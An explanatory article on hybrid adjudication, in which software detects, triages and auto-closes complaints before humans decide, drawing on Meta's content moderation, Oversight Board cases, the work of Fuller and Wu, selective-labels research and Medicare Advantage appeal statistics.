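# Hybrid adjudication: disputes sorted by algorithms and decided by humans

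## What is a hybrid adjudicative system?

A hybrid adjudicative system settles disputes by having software run the early stages and a human make the final decision. The software may search for suspected violations, take in complaints, rank them, close some of them, or assemble the file that the decision-maker reads. Social media companies enforce their content rules this way, and courts, arbitration providers, visa offices and health insurers use similar systems. What the software does in the early stages can determine the outcome of a dispute, even where no law or company rule gives a machine the power to decide.

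### One complaint from start to finish

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting a form-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The dispute ended nine months later at the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta, Instagram's owner, created to review its decisions on users' posts (Oversight Board, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, 2026).

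The day after the video went up, a Meta system that looks for harmful content likely to go viral flagged it, but it did not get priority for human review, so nobody looked at it. A few days later two users reported it as pornography, and neither report reached a reviewer. One of them appealed to Meta, but no reviewer opened the appeal either. The user then went to the Oversight Board and explained that the video impersonated a friend without her consent, and that the friend had already closed her account.

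Meta's specialists examined the video only after the Board raised the case with them. They left it up but restricted it to adults. Meta's rule against non-consensual intimate imagery requires some sign that the person shown did not consent, such as a report from her, and Meta said it had no indication that she was a real person. The Board received 13 public comments, questioned Meta and consulted outside experts. It disagreed with Meta and ordered the company to remove the post. According to Meta's page on the case, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), the Board issued its decision on 23 June 2026 and Meta promised to comply within seven days.

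The Integrity Institute's public comment on the case, *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review*, focused mainly on the middle of this sequence. Judging impersonation and intimate imagery depends on context, which automated classifiers cannot assess alone, so reports have to reach human reviewers.

A fake video of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting a game app went through a similar process. It drew over 600,000 views and more than 50 reports. According to the Oversight Board, the user who eventually brought the case had reported the video and then appealed, but neither the report nor the appeal got priority for human review. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, since the Board hears only a small selection of disputes.

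### Fuller's test for adjudication

Lawyers use "adjudication" in both a loose and a strict sense. ACUS, the federal body that advises on agency procedure, explains that the main American statute on the subject uses the word for any agency process that ends in a final disposition other than a rule. This definition is loose because it does not require a chance to argue.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that adjudication centres on the affected party's chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments, which an institution guarantees. He circulated his first version of the argument at Harvard Law School in 1957, and the standard text is *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). By his definition, neither a judge at a livestock fair nor a baseball umpire adjudicates, because their roles do not oblige them to hear arguments from the people affected. This is true even if the livestock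 judge is impartial and holds public office.

For Fuller, adjudication settles a dispute by a decision made after the people affected have had the opportunity to offer evidence and reasoned argument. They must have this opportunity, even if they waste or ignore it. The decision-maker must also have a duty to pay attention. A judge who sleeps through counsel's argument breaches that duty, whereas a voter who falls asleep during a televised campaign speech has done nothing very wrong. Finally, the decision must be defensible on general grounds, because otherwise the arguments would have been a farce.

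By that standard, the Instagram user received no adjudication from Meta before the Board stepped in. The user could file a report and an appeal, but nothing ensured that anyone would read them. The Board's procedure comes much closer because it accepts written submissions and publishes its reasons, though the statement it received came from a friend, not the woman depicted.

Fuller also described tasks that adjudication handles badly. He called them polycentric, meaning that each part of the decision changes all the others. In his example, two museums had to divide a bequest of paintings equally, and giving one the Renoir would change how much it wanted the Cézanne. Ranking a queue of complaints looks like such a task, although Fuller did not discuss it. Moving one complaint up moves others down, and the people who filed those are not there to object. Fuller thought managerial direction or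 contract suited such problems better. If so, a hybrid system joins two different activities, first managing scarce attention and then giving something like a hearing to the people whose complaints are selected.

### The stages of a case

*The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) argues for treating agency adjudication as a series of stages. Administrative lawyers tend to sort procedures by type instead, chiefly formal or informal. The staged approach fits hybrid systems well because software can run one stage of a case and a person the next.

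| Stage | What happens | Who or what acted in the Instagram case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or a person notices a suspected violation | Meta's software, then two users |
| Intake | The operator receives a complaint and records its grounds | Meta's reporting channel |
| Triage | Software sorts cases into those closed, delayed, fast-tracked or sent to a human | Meta's prioritization process, which sent nothing to a reviewer |
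| File preparation | Software or staff gather what the decision-maker will read | The Board, through questions, comments and consultation |
| Recommendation | Software or staff propose an outcome | None on record |
| Decision | A human settles the dispute | Meta's specialists, then the Board |
| Appeal | Someone asks for a fresh look at the outcome | One user, first to Meta and then to the Board |

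Real cases do not always keep to this order. The Instagram user had appealed twice before anyone at Meta examined the video.

An early stage is any step before the final decision. In proactive detection, software finds a suspected violation before anyone complains about it, as happened here on the second day. In escalation, software passes a case to a human decision-maker. The opposite is automatic closure, which ends a complaint or appeal without a human looking at it.

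In an earlier case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it ranked content for review by signals such as virality and the severity of the suspected violation. It also said that a report closed automatically if nobody reviewed it within 48 hours, according to a summary in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law. After the Board selected the case, Meta found that the post broke its bullying rule and removed it. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an appeal over an AI-generated nude image of an Indian public figure that also closed after 48 hours.

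Intake determines which facts are recorded with a case. The two Instagram users reported pornography. In the Board's account, the more important allegation, that the video imitated a real woman without her consent, appears only with the appeal to the Board. The Board asked Meta to add AI-generated sexualized impersonation as a separate category on its report and appeal forms. In September 2026, Meta still listed that change as being assessed for feasibility.

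### Wu's prediction

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argued that human courts would survive and that human–machine hybrids would be "the first replacement for human-only legal systems". He used "court" to mean any body, public or private, that resolves a dispute after hearing reasoned argument and explains its decision. This definition is close to Fuller's test, and it covers a company's review panel.

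He started from what software and humans each do well. Software works quickly and cheaply at large scale, and it can prevent a violation, while a court can only respond afterwards. But rules produce hard cases. Sometimes the software misses the context, as when someone says "I'm going to kill my husband" without meaning it. In other cases two values conflict, or following the rule to the letter would be absurd. And some decisions, such as a death sentence, have such high stakes that they seem to call for a human, however accurate the machine is.

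Wu tested the idea on the control of speech at Facebook and Twitter. Platforms at first relied on people to respond to complaints and take posts down by hand. They then added software to check posts before people did. YouTube launched Content ID in 2007 to compare uploaded videos with a database of copyrighted works, and the major platforms later adopted PhotoDNA to block child abuse material before it appeared. When Wu wrote the essay, Facebook had about 15,000 human reviewers, most of them contractors. Users whose posts they removed could appeal to another human, and hard cases could go through several levels of review.

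Small groups at the top of these companies argued over the hardest questions. Wu cited a debate among Google's lawyers, reported in 2008, about which YouTube videos to keep up after Turkey's government had objected to them. In 2018 Facebook announced plans for what became the Oversight Board, a court-like board of outsiders with around forty members sitting in panels of three. As Wu saw it, the companies were reinventing the court to decide the hard cases left over after they had automated the routine work.

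The case study is better evidence for that account of the platforms than for a forecast about public courts, because it covers one field, in which private companies write the rules and can redesign the procedure when they like. Wu acknowledged that he might be wrong in either direction, since software might learn to judge or might disappoint everyone. He also wrote before large language models came into general use, and his description of software as able to follow rules and replicate patterns, "but that's about it", is now dated.

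Wu compared the hybrid court to an aircraft on autopilot, where computers do most of the flying and the human pilot takes over in difficult or sensitive moments. A self-driving car, by contrast, is meant to do without the driver. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Wu called the "self-driving court" far-fetched and undesirable. He did expect courts to accept some automation, because there are more disputes than people can attend to and the legal system already copes through shortcuts such as plea agreements and private arbitration.

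The comparison is imperfect because a content reviewer sees only the cases that reach the queue and has no way to notice an emergency in the others. A pilot is in the cockpit for the whole flight and can read the instruments and take the controls at any time.

### Who decides when a human decides

Wu argued that hybrid systems are desirable, though his critics disagree. He thought their success depends on when and why a case reaches a human, and on "who decides when a human should decide". He called where that boundary is set the linchpin of the system.

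The nearest model he could find was certiorari, the procedure by which an appeal court such as the US Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear. He left open whether people, machines or some mixture should do the choosing. The Oversight Board works in a comparable way. In *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026), which announced the Instagram case, it acknowledges that it "cannot hear every appeal". It gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public discourse or raise important questions about Meta's policies.

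However, certiorari is a poor match for the earlier triage. When the Supreme Court declines a case, a lower court has normally heard the parties and given a judgment, which stands. When Meta's process passed over the Instagram reports, no one had reviewed them, and the video stayed up by default.

### Three arrangements behind one phrase

The phrase "a human in the loop" is used for very different systems. In some, software decides and a human hears appeals. In automated speed enforcement, for example, a camera can record the car and a ticket arrive by post, with a person considering the case only if the driver objects. Because people must ask for human review, these systems depend heavily on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn of, challenge and change a decision or a sorting step. The usual statistic is the reversal rate, the share of reviewed or appealed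 decisions that the reviewer changes.

In other systems, software recommends and a human decides every case. Some American courts use software this way to help set bail and sentences. Wu thought this "exactly backward" because he wanted machines to handle routine filings and judges to make decisions with such an impact on people's lives. Defendants do still get a human decision-maker, but that person may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If the human merely signs what the software proposes, the result may also count as a solely automated decision, the legal category for a decision taken without meaningful human involvement.

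A third possibility is that software chooses which cases a human sees. A careful, independent reviewer who is free to overrule the software may still never see a well-founded complaint. Recall measures the share of all well-founded complaints that the triage step escalates. If users file 1,000 well-founded complaints and the software escalates 300, recall is 30 percent, however well the reviewers handle those 300. A reversal rate calculated from the reviewers' work would leave out the other 700.

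One procedure can combine all of these. Binns and Veale point out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that a process with several stages may automate the outcome for some people and not for others. A right to appeal does not remove the difficulty if appeals are triaged too. The Instagram user could in principle challenge Meta's inaction before a human reviewer, but the appeal, like the original report, was not given enough priority to reach one.

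## How can an algorithm change the outcome when a human makes the final decision?

Software can change the outcome of a dispute in five ways while leaving the final decision to a person. It can affect which cases a person sees, the order in which they see them, what the file contains, which result applies until someone acts, and how much effort it takes to object. The first of these affected the Instagram user's appeal to Meta, which failed because nobody there opened it.

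### Selection

Suppose a tenants' complaints office receives 500 complaints a week and has enough staff to read 50. Software scores every complaint, and the staff read the 50 with the highest scores. Nobody reads the other 450, including any that the staff would have decided in the tenant's favor.

Social media companies do this on a far larger scale. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) model a system in which software provisionally keeps or removes each new post, decides whether it joins the queue for human review, and picks the next post whenever a reviewer becomes free. They cite Facebook figures from spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. With about four million posts per reviewer per month, some selection was unavoidable.

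### Order and delay

A correct decision can come too late to have much effect. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used 2024 records from the European Union's public database of moderation decisions to measure how long five large platforms took to take down posts they removed as illegal. Some posts had stayed up for weeks or months. The researchers then simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts, modelled on Twitter, at different removal speeds. Removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw the posts, but removal after more than a couple of weeks made almost no difference. Delays that long were typical on most of the platforms.

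The simulation makes simplifying assumptions, such as that illegal posts are as appealing as other posts. The study measures delays from the moment of posting, which includes both detection and review, so it cannot show how much of the delay came from a queue.

When software ranks a queue, the ranking determines whose cases are delayed. If 1,200 cases arrive each day and reviewers finish 1,000, the backlog grows by 200 a day. Under a strict ranking, the lowest cases may wait forever. If the operator also automatically closes unread cases after a set time, as Meta did, a low-ranked case can be closed before anyone reads it.

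Speed can also conflict with quality. Makhijani and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, built a simulator that helped plan staffing and set priorities in content moderation. They pointed out that sending a post to the reviewer best suited to judge it may mean a longer wait.

### Framing

The human decides from a file that software may have shaped. A reviewer who opened the Instagram reports, which carried the label "pornography", would have checked for nudity and might never have asked about consent.

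Software can also draft part of the assessment. Tan, Sagan and colleagues tried this with peer review in *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026). They divided a review into ten aspects and had a large language model assess all of them. A selection rule then chose a few aspects to ask a human about, and a statistical model combined the answers to predict the paper's final score. On around 3,400 papers from a machine-learning conference, this method predicted the score about as well as full human review while using 20 to 30 percent of the human information.

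That is a large saving, but the test measured agreement with the scores that papers had received, which may have been wrong. Tan and colleagues also cite evidence that language models tend to be too generous as reviewers. Their statistical model can learn to correct for consistent generosity, but it is less likely to catch an unusual flaw in an aspect that no human examined.

Showing a reviewer the software's answer can also affect the decision. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw a model's prediction shifted their judgments towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is closely related to automation bias.

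### Defaults

A default result applies to each case until a human acts, and it becomes the outcome if no human ever does. Suppose two platforms receive reports about the same 1,000 posts and have time to review the same 100. One leaves unreviewed posts online and the other takes them down. Even if their reviewers agreed on all 100 cases, the platforms would treat the remaining 900 posts in opposite ways.

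In Lykouris and Weng's model, the software sets the default separately for each type of post, choosing to keep or remove it based on which has the lower expected harm. A single rule for all posts is easier to explain, but it makes the same side wait for relief every time, either the person depicted or insulted if posts stay up, or the person who posted them if they come down.

### Burden

A process may also involve a human only if the affected person asks for one. Health insurance in the United States provides some of the best figures on how often people do. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to government-run Medicare, require advance approval, called prior authorization, for some treatments. According to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, the plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024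 (7.7 percent of the total).

Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials in 2024, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF. The 2024 figures imply about 470,000 appeals and more than 3.6 million denials that stood because nobody objected. They include denials made with and without software, but a hybrid system in which a human reviews a decision only after someone objects would depend on the same willingness to appeal.

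### The chance that a well-founded complaint succeeds

Once someone has filed a well-founded complaint, its prospects depend on two steps:

*chance that it succeeds = chance that it is escalated × chance that the human upholds it*

The triage step's recall is the share of well-founded complaints that it escalates to human reviewers. Multiplying recall by the share of those complaints that reviewers uphold gives the chance that a well-founded complaint succeeds. To account for people who have good grounds but never complain, the result must also be multiplied by the share who do.

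Suppose an operator receives 100,000 complaints, of which 10,000 are well founded. Software escalates 10,000 complaints, 6,000 of them well founded, and closes the other 90,000. Reviewers decide correctly 95 percent of the time, whether or not a complaint is well founded.

| | Well founded | Unfounded | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filed | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Closed by triage | 4,000 | 86,000 | 90,000 |
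| Escalated | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Upheld by a human | 5,700 | 200 | 5,900 |
| Rejected by a human | 300 | 3,800 | 4,100 |

Triage passes 60 percent of well-founded complaints to the reviewers (its recall), and the reviewers uphold 95 percent of those, so a well-founded complaint has a 57 percent chance of success (0.60 × 0.95). Of the 4,300 well-founded complaints that fail, triage accounts for 4,000 and the reviewers for 300. Perfect reviewers would raise the success rate only to 60 percent. Increasing recall to 70 percent with the existing reviewers would raise it to 66.5 percent.

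The operator could truthfully say that 95.5 percent of all complaints ended correctly, even though 43 percent of the well-founded complaints failed. The overall figure is high because most complaints were unfounded and most of those failed.

Triage is still useful here. If the same reviewers read 10,000 complaints chosen at random, they would see about 1,000 well-founded ones and uphold 950. The software makes success six times as likely as it would be under random selection. Whether 57 percent is acceptable depends on what else the operator could do, such as hiring more reviewers or improving the ranking.

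An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 8,000 of the well-founded complaints are in a language for which the software's recall is 65 percent, and 2,000 are in a language for which it is 40 percent. Triage escalates 5,200 from the larger group and 800 from the smaller, again 6,000 in total. Reviewers uphold 95 percent of the escalated complaints in each group. The chance of success is therefore 61.75 percent for the larger group and 38 percent for the smaller. An audit of the reviewers' decisions would not find this gap, because the reviewers treat both groups alike.

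### Where to set the cut-off

Most triage software gives each case a score, and someone has to decide which scores send a case to a human reviewer. With one threshold, the software escalates every case above it and closes the rest. Lowering the threshold raises recall but gives the reviewers more to read. In the example, a lower threshold might escalate 20,000 complaints and catch 8,000 of the well-founded ones. Success would rise to 76 percent, but the number of reviews would double.

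When a system uses two thresholds, software rejects cases that score below the lower one and accepts those that score above the upper one, without a human decision. Humans see only the cases in between. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) worked out how to set the thresholds on a fixed review budget.

The framework assumes perfect reviewers and calibrated scores, meaning that four in a hundred complaints scored 0.04 are well founded. The expected number of well-founded complaints wrongly closed is then the sum of all the scores below the lower threshold. In the worked example, 90,000 complaints with an average score of about 0.044 are closed, so the expected loss is about 4,000 well-founded complaints. Each closure looks reasonable because it has a 96 percent chance of being right, so the losses are visible only in the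 total.

Which band of scores goes to human review depends on what the operator wants to maximize. Muric and Minton show that the number of correct decisions overall is highest when humans review the cases with scores closest to 0.5, where the software is most likely to be wrong. The band may move lower if the operator uses F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of accepted cases that are truly positive. A human might review a complaint with a score of 0.2 under one measure but not the other, so the choice of measure determines who gets a hearing.

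*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compared two ways of choosing comments for moderators to review. Sending them the comments with uncertain model predictions made much better use of their decisions than sending them the comments the model rated most toxic. The gain in the combined accuracy of model and moderators was smaller.

Real scores are often poorly calibrated. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compares eight models on one content moderation dataset. Their calibration error, roughly the average gap between score and actual frequency, ranged from 0.034 to 0.189. A score of 0.1 can therefore correspond to different actual frequencies under different models, and an operator that changes its model without resetting the threshold may change whose disputes reach a human.

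Rescaling the scores can reduce this error, but it does not help if the model gives its mistakes high confidence scores, because those cases then fall outside the range sent to human reviewers. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, found that human review removed errors faster when a model's confidence was lower on the items it got wrong.

### Predicting when a human would do better

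A threshold based on the software's own uncertainty ignores how well a person would handle the case. Some cases are hard for everyone, and sending those to a human gains little. Research on learning to defer tries to estimate how well both the software and the person would do. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2018, and Raghu and colleagues with some of the later work.

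Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, gave an early and clear account of it as a problem of triage. They used photographs of the back of the eye to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. For each image they computed a triage score:

*triage score = expected human error − expected algorithm error*

The algorithm handled the images with the highest scores, and doctors spent their time on the rest. The error rate was about 5.5 percent for doctors alone and about 4 percent for the algorithm alone, but it fell to about 3.5 percent with the best division of work. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40 percent of the images, so doctors could give more opinions on the difficult ones. Giving software every case may therefore not be the best policy, even where it is better than people on average.

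Later researchers also accounted for the queue of cases awaiting human review. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time because the number of posts and the number of available reviewers keep changing. Their method compares the expected harm of leaving a post unreviewed with the congestion that one more review would cause. This uses staff efficiently, but identical posts may be treated differently on quiet and busy days. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) extends the approach to a language model that either answers a question itself or passes it to overloaded experts, and accounts for both the cost of expert review and the delay.

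Many of these methods assume that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same whatever cases the software sends. Pesenti and colleagues tested that assumption with 226 paid online participants, who each sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants correctly classified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the pictures, but only 62 percent when they made up 90 percent. The participants may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, though the evidence for that explanation is exploratory.

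Sorting galaxies is very different from judging complaints, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But triage does change the mix of cases. In the worked example, 10 percent of all complaints are well founded, compared with 60 percent of those the reviewers see. Pesenti and colleagues also tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer diagnosis made up about 3 percent of the training images. When set to defer about a tenth of all images to a human, the methods deferred between 38 and 48 percent of those with the rarer diagnosis. This is good for recall if the rare cases are the ones that matter, but it also means that an operator that improves triage cannot assume its reviewers will still be right 95 percent of the time.

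### The selective labels problem

Raghu and colleagues could calculate error rates because several doctors had graded each image in their evaluation set. An operator that closes complaints unread has no human judgments of those complaints, so it can't calculate how often it was wrong to close them. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the true outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision selected.

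In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) gives an example from his own work for a company that made small loans. When an officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. When an officer refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Bad loans show up in the lender's accounts, but the harm from a wrongly refused loan falls mainly on the applicant and does not appear in the data.

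Lakkaraju and colleagues named the selective labels problem in 2017. Their main example, discussed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), was bail, where nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers had described a similar problem in 1983 as verification bias, which arises because only some patients receive the test that settles a diagnosis. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that the outcome of a call to a child-maltreatment hotline is known only if a worker decides to take the case further. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the fields where the problem arises.

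In the worked example, the operator would see that reviewers upheld 5,900 of 10,000 complaints. It would see the same result whether triage had missed no well-founded complaints or 20,000. The recall of 60 percent is known only because the example supplies it. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate how well a system performs, and that checks of its legal compliance may go wrong as a result.

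The gap can also perpetuate itself, since reviewers' decisions often become training data for the next version of the software. If triage misses most well-founded complaints in one language, the software gets few examples of them to learn from. Lykouris and Weng's method therefore sends some posts to reviewers mainly so that the software can learn from them.

Statistical methods can partly make up for the missing outcomes. One approach is to estimate them, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses differences between decision-makers. If similar applicants go to strict and lenient loan officers, the lenient officers' records show what happens to some people whom the strict ones would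 have refused. This is harder to apply when one program screens every complaint by the same rule, because there is no more lenient screener to compare it with. The direct remedy is for people to examine a sample of the closed cases.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The same gap affects the figure that operators and their critics quote most often. In 2024, appeals wholly or partly overturned 80.7 percent of contested Medicare Advantage denials. People choose which denials to appeal, and they may choose the ones they expect to win, so the figure doesn't show that about four in five of all denials were wrong.

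If every appeal was decided correctly and partial reversals count as errors, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9 percent, if all the uncontested denials were right, to about 98 percent, if all of them were wrong. The reversal rate and the appeal rate together cannot narrow that range. A reversal may also rest on a document the insurer did not have when it first decided.

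Differences in overturn rates between insurers are also hard to interpret. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, published in August 2026, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers in the United States denied 12 percent of standard requests and overturned 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. Insurers on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces denied 18 percent and overturned 43 percent of appealed denials. Medicare Advantage insurers may make worse denials, or their members may bring stronger appeals.

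Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* reports that, among the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, Centene overturned 93 percent of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente overturned 40 percent. A low rate could mean that an insurer seldom denies valid requests, or that its appeal reviewers seldom admit mistakes.

A reversal rate can fall even as a system improves. In the worked example, reviewers uphold 59 percent of the complaints they see. With the lower threshold, they would receive 8,000 well-founded and 12,000 unfounded complaints and uphold 8,200 of the 20,000, or 41 percent. But a well-founded complaint's chance of success would rise from 57 to 76 percent.

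## How do online platforms divide the work between detection software and human reviewers?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses software to find suspected violations, rank them and act on many of them. People write the rules, test the software and decide the cases Meta considers most complex or serious. Since January 2025, Meta has narrowed what its software searches for and has given language models much of the work that human reviewers used to do. YouTube's Content ID software compares videos with a library of copyrighted works, and when an uploader disputes a match, the copyright owner responds first.

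### How a post moves through Meta's system

A post comes to Meta's attention when software flags it or a user reports it. In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would stop scanning for "less severe policy violations", which it did not specify, and would look only for content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. According to a Reuters report in The Telegraph India, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said earlier efforts had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no error rates. The Oversight Board complained in April 2025 that Meta had made the changes hastily and without saying whether it had examined their effect on human rights.

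Under the new policy, Meta learns of many insults and mocking videos only if someone complains. This should reduce wrongful removals, because harmless posts can't be flagged by mistake in a scan that is no longer run. But the people affected have to find the posts themselves. Meta still searches for some content. Eight months after the announcement, its software for spotting harmful content likely to go viral flagged the Instagram video of the woman in the dress.

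Users who report a post to Meta have to choose from the categories on its form, which can vary depending on where they live. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* reports that only residents of Texas and Florida had a form that listed deepfake intimate imagery as a reason. In March 2026 Meta also began rolling out an AI support assistant that lets users report scams, impersonation and other problematic content, according to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*.

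Who complains can also matter. Meta runs a "trusted partner" program for organisations that flag harmful content. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* reports that one of Meta's stated reasons for not treating a fake video of a Scottish councillor as misinformation was that no trusted partner had reported it. The councillor had reported it herself. Press attention can be more effective. Facebook users shared a fake video of the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race nearly 30,000 times, and Meta quickly shut down the account behind it after the *Irish Independent* got in touch.

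Software ranks the reports and can act on a post without waiting for a person. In a 2025 case, Meta's software flagged a manipulated protest video as possible misinformation, showed it to fewer users outside the United States and queued it for fact-checkers. The fact-checkers had too many posts and never reached it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. About 100,000 people saw the video. The software's provisional limit on the video's reach stood as the outcome until a user took the case to Meta's Oversight Board.

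Software can also remove posts outright. Meta keeps banks of images that human reviewers have found to break its rules, and its software searches for copies and deletes them. The reviewers judged the original image but not the later post, which may have a different caption or purpose.

As the previous sections described, Meta has closed reports and appeals automatically when nobody reviewed them in time. This can hurt both the person who posted the content and the person who complained. Silicon UK's *Meta Ordered To Clean Up AI-Generated Porn By Oversight Board* covers two Oversight Board decisions from 2024. In one case, Meta removed an AI-generated nude image of an American public figure, then automatically closed the appeal from the user who posted it. The Board agreed with the removal, so closing the appeal did not harm that user, but a user with a good case would have faced the same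 obstacle.

In the last step, people on the Oversight Board decide. PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026) explains that Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. Meta funds the Board through a trust intended to protect its independence and has committed at least $35 million a year through 2027.

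Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists the work that the company still reserves for people: setting policies, training and testing the models, and making "the most complex, high-impact decisions". Its two examples of such decisions are the final decision when a user appeals against the loss of an account, and informing law enforcement when the law requires it. Meta does not make the same commitment for appeals about a single post, so someone who reports a fake video has no assurance that a person will decide the case.

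### The move to language models

Meta had for years used AI to detect spam and abuse, and had paid people at companies such as Accenture to review posts. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had recently begun testing tools built on large language models and would soon cut back on outside reviewers, a change it announced on 19 March 2026. RTÉ reported that Meta thought the new systems suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

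Meta promised to move gradually to "AI-first enforcement", adopting it only where the new technology had consistently done better than its existing systems in all its tests. It also said the new systems covered the languages of 98 percent of people online, whereas the old ones had covered about 80 languages.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises *Financial Times* reporting from June 2026 that language models replaced roughly half of all requests for human moderation at Meta in 2025. Meta planned to raise the share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. Yet in March it had said it was "experimenting" with the technology, possibly referring to newer models or to a different part of the process.

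The reported half is a share of the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, not of all posts, most of which never reach a reviewer. It may consist mainly of easy cases. Even so, escalation no longer guarantees human review, because a language model can now answer a report that has passed triage and reached the step where a reviewer used to read it.

The *Financial Times* also reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to the quality of the models' decisions. It has published several of its own figures to support this, none of them audited.

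| Area | Meta's claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of content rules | 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and 10% more violations caught | How often the reviewers were wrong, and in which languages |
| Adult sexual solicitation | More than twice as much violating content caught as by people, with over 60% fewer mistakes | How many posts the software and the people each examined |
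| Scams to steal login details | 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many attempts still succeed |
| Impersonation of well-known people | 80% fewer user reports | Whether people who are not famous benefited |

The first claim is the broadest, and The Decoder reports that the tests behind it date from March 2026 onward. Both percentages are relative to the human reviewers' results. If reviewers made 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the models would make 87. If reviewers caught 600 of 1,000 violations, the models would catch 660 and still miss 340. Without the reviewers' error and detection rates, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the models are good or only better than poor reviewers.

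An average can also improve while some users fare worse. Suppose nine-tenths of decisions concern posts in major languages, where the models cut the error rate from 10 to 8 percent, while the rate for the remaining tenth rises from 10 to 15 percent. The overall rate falls to 8.7 percent, which is 13 percent fewer mistakes. The Oversight Board has asked Meta for accuracy data that would allow comparisons between languages and regions. According to the Board's account, that recommendation was still pending, and 73 of its recommendations were still in progress as of May 2026.

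The best argument for language models is that they could read every report, so platforms would no longer have to close some automatically because reviewers run out of time. Even a model somewhat worse than a human reviewer could help more people with well-founded complaints if nobody would otherwise read them. In the previous section's worked example, triage closed 4,000 well-founded complaints unread. A model that read all of those and upheld half would help 2,000 people, though it would also uphold some of the 86,000 unfounded complaints in the same pile. Meta has not said that it uses the models to end automatic closure.

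In June a Meta insider told the *Financial Times* that the models still removed harmless posts or hid them from other users without notice, and that Meta had too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Later in 2026 workers told *The Guardian* that layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds, leaving "skeleton teams". They said the automated tools handled nuance badly, especially in languages other than English, and removed legitimate posts quickly while users had few ways to appeal. Meta denied political bias, said users could appeal, and repeated its figures of 13 and 10 percent.

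The employees see the work firsthand, but their jobs are at stake and they have not given error rates. As the calculation above shows, the models could make fewer mistakes on average but more in languages other than English, so the employees' account and Meta's could both be true.

*The Guardian* also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the monthly rate. Meta may have taken down more accounts, or more people may have reported takedowns to the group. The count also does not separate mistakes from justified removals.

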